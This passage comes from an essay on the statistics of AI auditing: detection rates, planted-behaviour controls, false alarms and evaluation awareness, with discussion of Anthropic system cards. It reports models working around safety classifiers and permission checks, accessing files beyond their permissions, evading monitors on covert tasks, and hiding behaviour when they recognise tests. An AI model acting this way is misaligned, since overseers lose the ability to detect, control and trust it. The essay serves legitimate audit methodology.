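An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour a model might have will be tempted to use the average rate for chat, 35.5%. But that average covers some behaviours that chat exposed in nearly every run and others that it hardly ever exposed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that half of the possible behaviours are easy to find, with a 65% chance per run, and half are hard, with a 6% chance. The average is still 35.5%, but the miss probability is now

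M = ½ × 0.35^n + ½ × 0.94^n

The table shows how confident an auditor can be that a behaviour is absent after n runs that find nothing. The last column also assumes a 5% chance that, if the behaviour is present, no run could expose it, for instance because it appears only after a secret phrase.

| Null runs | One rate of 35.5% | Half at 65%, half at 6% | The same mixture, 5% unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
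| 1 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 95.9% | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| 8 | 99.3% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| 16 | 99.98% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| 41 | over 99.99% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 99.97% | 98.7% |

After eight null runs, an auditor who relied on the average would report more than 99% confidence that the behaviour is absent, when the correct figure is 93%. Eight runs would expose nearly all of the easy behaviours but only 39% of the hard ones, so almost all of the remaining 7% is the chance that a hard behaviour is present. Each further run has only a 6% chance of finding a hard behaviour if there is one, so reaching 99% confidence takes 41 runs in total.

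The problem persists even if hard behaviours are uncommon. If they made up a tenth of the possibilities, the average detection rate would be 59%. An auditor relying on that average would conclude that four runs were enough, when 15 would be needed.

Switching tools can help much more than adding runs. Suppose an auditor has found nothing in eight runs with chat, and a second tool has a 50% chance per run of exposing a hard behaviour. Reaching 99% confidence would take three runs with the second tool, or 33 more with chat. Auditors seldom know in advance which tool will suit the behaviour, so they have a reason to divide their runs among several.

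No number of runs is enough to reach the goal in the last column. The floor formula for an unreachable share gives a minimum probability of presence of 0.01/0.81, or 1.2%, so confidence in absence can't exceed 98.8%.

### What planted controls can support

These calculations assume the detection rates are known. An auditor can instead estimate M for the whole audit by running the same procedure on models with planted behaviours. The procedure has to include pooling the runs and any human review, because real evidence often gets lost at those stages. The planted behaviours serve as controls, like the dummies that searchers scatter over a search area.

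Suppose the audit finds all of 20 controls. This doesn't show that it finds everything, because an audit that misses one behaviour in 30 would probably have done the same. If every value of M from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, the average value afterwards is

M = (controls missed + 1) / (controls tried + 2)

which is Laplace's rule of succession. With no misses in 20, M is 1/22, or 4.5%. A null result on the suspect model then lowers a prior of 0.2 to 1.1%, so confidence in absence is 98.9%.

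| Controls tried, all found | Estimated M | Confidence in absence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/5 | 95.2% |
| 14 | 1/16 | 98.5% |
| 20 | 1/22 | 98.9% |
| 23 | 1/25 | 99.0% |
| 56 | 1/58 | 99.6% |
| 248 | 1/250 | 99.9% |

The table does not include the number of runs in the audit. An audit that found all 20 of its controls is capped at 98.9% whether it has 41 runs or 4,000. An auditor with a more optimistic prior about M would get a higher figure, but the extra confidence would come from the auditor's opinion of the method, not from the controls.

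Controls should also differ from one another. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and an audit that exposes flattery in one model will probably expose it in the other three that have it. A perfect score on AuditBench supports 98.5% confidence if only the behaviour affects whether an audit succeeds, and 99.6% if all 56 models count as separate tests. The way researchers planted a behaviour also affects how hard it is to find, so the right figure is probably between the two.

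A 41-run audit on each of 248 controls would take about 10,000 runs, slightly fewer than Sheshadri and colleagues carried out for their benchmark, so the computing is feasible. Inventing 248 hidden behaviours that really differ from each other would be much harder.

If the 41-run audit has the 4% miss probability calculated earlier, it has a 55% chance of missing at least one of 20 controls. One miss doubles the estimate of M to 2/22 and lowers confidence to 97.8%. The auditor would then need 48 controls in total, with no further misses, to get back to 99%.

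Auditing the suspect model a second time may not raise the cap on confidence. Here M is the share of behaviours that the audit misses, and if it misses the same ones every time, a second null result adds nothing. The auditor could test for this by repeating the audit on the controls it missed, but not if it caught every control the first time.

This assumes that the real behaviour, if there is one, is as easy to find as the controls. Planted behaviours are probably easier to find, as planted software bugs turned out to be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a real behaviour is unlike any of the controls, and that the audit would find only half of such behaviours. Confidence then falls from 98.9% to 97.8% with 20 controls, and from 99.9% to 98.7% with 248. The extra 228 controls add less than a percentage point, and the auditor would learn more from a few controls of the kind the existing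 ones don't cover.

### False alarms and the evidential ceiling

An audit can also wrongly flag a clean model, and this changes how to interpret an audit that finds nothing. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) works out the consequences for red-teaming, which is deliberately attacking a model to see whether it will misbehave. Kaur is at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security firm. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check.

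Let q1 be the probability that a test draws harmful behaviour from a model with elevated risk, and q0 the probability that it does so with a model of acceptable risk. If n independent tests find nothing, they multiply the odds of elevated risk by

[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

This is the earlier correction for false alarms, applied n times.

In one of Kaur's examples, a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failure then divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine, which lowers a prior probability of 20% to 2.7%. If the team also succeeds against 85% of safe models, each failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. If it succeeds against 90% of both, its failure is no evidence that the model is safe. Attack success rate, a common way to score red-teaming, measures only q1, the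 success rate against unsafe models, so it is the same in all three cases.

In the worked audit, suppose that 35.5% of runs on a model with the behaviour end in an alarm, as do 10% of runs on a clean model. Each null run then multiplies the odds by 0.645/0.9, or 0.72, so the auditor needs ten null runs instead of eight. Only 35% of clean models would get through ten runs without an alarm, and only 1.3% would get through 41. A long audit will therefore hardly ever end in a null result unless somebody investigates each alarm and dismisses the false ones. Dismissing a true alarm adds to M. If the reviewer would misjudge the same evidence every time, the mistake acts like an unreachable share.

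Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change belief within a fixed testing budget. Rescoring or regrouping the same results can't raise it. For a benchmark, a fixed list of prompts, Kaur compares a model that gives harmful responses at a certain rate with a model that gives them half as often. The number of prompts needed rises steeply as harm becomes rarer:

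| Harm rate of the worse model | Null prompts to divide the odds by 10 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

If the alternative were a model that never gave a harmful response, about half as many prompts would be enough. Moving from a prior of 0.2 to 99% confidence that a model is the safer of the two takes 637 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and about 64,000 at 0.01%. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. With a budget of 100,000 prompts, a null result can't halve the odds that the model is the more harmful one if the harm rate is below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur argues that where a danger might be this rare, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of longer benchmarks, but doesn't claim that any particular danger is.

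A clean result is stronger evidence when harms are more common. Suppose the worse of two possible models responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and the better one to 0.5%. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, then divides the odds of the worse model by about 14. Even one harmful response would divide them by about 7, because the worse model would give about five on average. A harmful response can lower the odds in this way only when both models do some harm. If the auditor is testing whether a behaviour exists at all, one confirmed instance proves that it does.

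The prompts in a benchmark count as separate trials only if they are independent, but many come from shared templates. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of similar prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 153 independent ones.

An adaptive campaign is a more extreme case. An expert who sends a model a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has carried out one trial. A second trial means starting again with another operator or random seed and nothing carried over. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting messages as trials. In the worked audit, each run is likewise one trial, however many questions the agent asks.

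A campaign that distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones well can still provide more evidence than a very long benchmark. By the formula, one failure by the 90%-and-10% team carries about as much evidence as 4,400 null prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. Real red teams may not have rates like these. Checking requires a known unsafe model to measure q1 and known safe models, which are harder to find, to measure q0. If an evaluator can only put an upper limit on q0, using that limit in the formula gives a conservative result.

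A null result also applies only to prompts like the ones tried. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user questions and found that benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. A model could pass every prompt in a benchmark and still behave badly on a kind of request that the benchmark almost never includes. The comparison is weak evidence about deliberate attackers, whose requests may be closer to the benchmarks than ordinary users' are.

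### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently if it infers that someone is testing it. How much this matters depends on whether a model with the hidden behaviour would recognise all of the runs as tests or only some.

Suppose the model recognises 43% of runs as tests, at random, and behaves well in those. The average detection rate falls from 35.5% to 20.2%, and under the simple calculation the auditor needs 15 null runs instead of 8, but the search still works. If something common to every run reveals that it is a test, such as an implausible file on the simulated computer, extra runs don't help. A 10% probability that the model would recognise every run and hide its behaviour makes the unreachable share 10%, so with a prior of 0.2, confidence in absence can't rise above 97.6%. Kaur makes a similar argument from information theory. If a model settles on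 one policy for all tests, all the tests together can reveal no more about the model than that policy does.

Planted controls don't measure this effect unless the control models also recognise tests and hide. If they behave the same way whether or not they are being tested, they will be easier to find than a model that hides, and the calculated M will be too low.

The 43% comes from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, as described by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the audit's conversations, and a judge model scored each from 1 to 10. In 43% of them the score was 6 or more, meaning that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1. These scores don't show that either model was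 hiding anything. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might go along with an obviously artificial story and look worse than it is. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. Without one, an auditor can't tell whether a few more runs would deal with the problem or whether it limits what any number of runs can show.

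### How Anthropic words a null result

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, Anthropic says that it monitored the model's use inside the company and "did not find any instances of sandbagging, overtly malicious actions", or long-term strategic deception. The wording is careful because it reports what the monitoring found without claiming that the behaviours are absent. But the statement doesn't include the probability that the monitoring would have caught such behaviour, so a reader can't work out how much more confident to be that the behaviour is absent.

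The monitoring did catch other behavior. The model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs covered, and tried to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.001%. Like the oil drums in the Air France search, these finds show that the method can detect small things, but they don't establish its detection rate.

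A figure closer to a miss probability comes from LinuxArena, which tests whether a model can carry out a covert task without a monitoring model catching it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 22% of attempts when it answered without extended reasoning and in 13.9% when it reasoned first. If 22% were the chance of missing a single covert act, finding nothing would lower a 20% prior probability that one had occurred only to 5.2%. A model that acted several times would be much more likely to be caught. A model waiting for a better opportunity would give the monitor nothing to catch, so its clean record would not be evidence either way.

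Anthropic also ran an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios. In each session, investigator models probed the audited model, and a judge model scored it on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. The earlier test with planted saboteurs showed that an average score is a poor basis for declaring one behaviour absent.

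Suppose we nevertheless treat the audit as a search, with independent sessions and a judge that never overlooks anything. The audit would then have only a 1.7% chance of missing a behaviour that appears in one session in 1,000, so finding nothing would raise confidence in its absence from 80% to 99.6%. If the behaviour appears in one session in 10,000, the chance of missing it would be about 66%, and confidence would rise only to 86%. Actual confidence must be lower in both cases, because the judge is fallible and most scenarios were used twice.

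Anthropic asked another of its models to review a draft of its alignment assessment, and the reviewer noted thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic acknowledged the limit, replying that "no feasible number of investigations could characterize them well", and called this inherent in behavioural testing. Kaur's calculation leads to the same conclusion.

Anthropic also lists seven blind spots that the audit covered lightly or not at all. They include very long tasks, groups of models working together, conversations in languages other than English, and flaws in the simulated computers that could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Anthropic doesn't estimate the probability that a hidden behaviour would lie in one of these blind spots, and without that estimate, we can't calculate an upper limit on confidence.

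Outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that Anthropic's internal evaluations had missed. In the mildest, the model exploited a flaw in a partner's test environment to read files it should not have had access to, in one of thousands of trials. When the partner searched its older records, it found that Claude Fable 5 had done the same thing on the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, partly because the models did not try to hide what they did.

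Anthropic rates the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", but before August 2026 it rated the risk "very low". It raised the rating because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". A searcher who learns that their equipment was worse than it seemed should similarly become less confident that the target is absent, because their earlier null results count for less.

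A rating of "low" can't be converted into a probability that a hidden behaviour is present, because it concerns catastrophic harm and also rests on arguments that the models could not do much in secret. Anthropic comes closer to a statement about presence in its earlier risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, writing, "We do not believe it has dangerous coherent goals". This is a posterior belief given without a number, and readers can't tell how much of it comes from the tests and how much Anthropic believed already.

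The rating was still "low" for the next model, Mythos 5.2, in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on that model's system card, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with the rating but describes such assessments as "a function of vibes". Setting the prior probably requires judgement, but developers can measure M on planted controls. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models suitable as controls, but almost none publish how often their tests detect them.

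### What an auditor should report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with more than 20 entries for each kind of harm. An auditor looking for a hidden behaviour could use fewer, starting with a description of the behaviour and the lowest frequency at which the audit was meant to find it. Next would come the number of runs started afresh, with any harmful responses counted in the same unit. Readers can easily lose track of the unit. For example, Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that four of 328 prompts produced a harmful response, but the model answered each prompt five times. As Kaur points out, readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what matters to users.

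The most important figure is the number of planted controls that the whole audit found, out of the total planted. It should be broken down by kind of behaviour, since an average can hide a kind that the audit almost never finds. The number of clean models that the audit wrongly flagged should be reported too. If the audit found 20 controls out of 20 and flagged none of 20 clean models, the estimated chance of a null result is 1/22 when a behaviour is present and 21/22 when it is absent. A null result then divides the odds of presence by 21, so if the prior probability of presence was 0.2, confidence in absence rises to 98.8%.

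Controls can go out of date, so the auditor should say which model, auditor and tools they were tested with. Anthropic found a similar problem with its checks on the environments in which it trains models to use computers. The checks had missed that some environments rewarded the model for guessing passwords. This was partly because Anthropic had tested the environments with older models that were not capable enough to find the tricks, and partly because it had not rechecked old environments after improving its checks.

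The auditor should then list the behaviours and situations that the audit could not reach, and say whether the model seemed to recognise the tests and, if so, how it acted differently. Where possible, the auditor should give a rough probability that a behaviour the model has would fall under each item, so that readers can work out the limit on how confident the audit can make them.

An auditor should report the prior and the required confidence separately from the test results, because they depend on judgement and on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur's decision rule is to release a model when the odds of elevated risk are no higher than the loss from an unnecessary delay divided by the loss from releasing an unsafe model. Under this rule, an auditor who asks for 99% confidence is treating an unsafe release as 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. A regulator who thinks it is 1,000 times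 as bad needs about 99.9% confidence. With a prior of 0.2, reaching that level takes a test with about 248 controls in which the auditor finds every one.

A statement of the illustrative audit might read: "We made 41 independent runs and did not confirm any hidden behaviour of the kind described. The same procedure found 20 of 20 planted behaviours and flagged none of 20 clean models. For behaviours as detectable as those, this result lowers the odds that one is present by a factor of about 21. It is not evidence about behaviours that need a secret phrase, or about a model that recognises every test." A reader who initially thought a behaviour like the planted ones was 20% likely to be present would now put the probability at 1.2%, and one who started at 50% would now put it at 4.5%.
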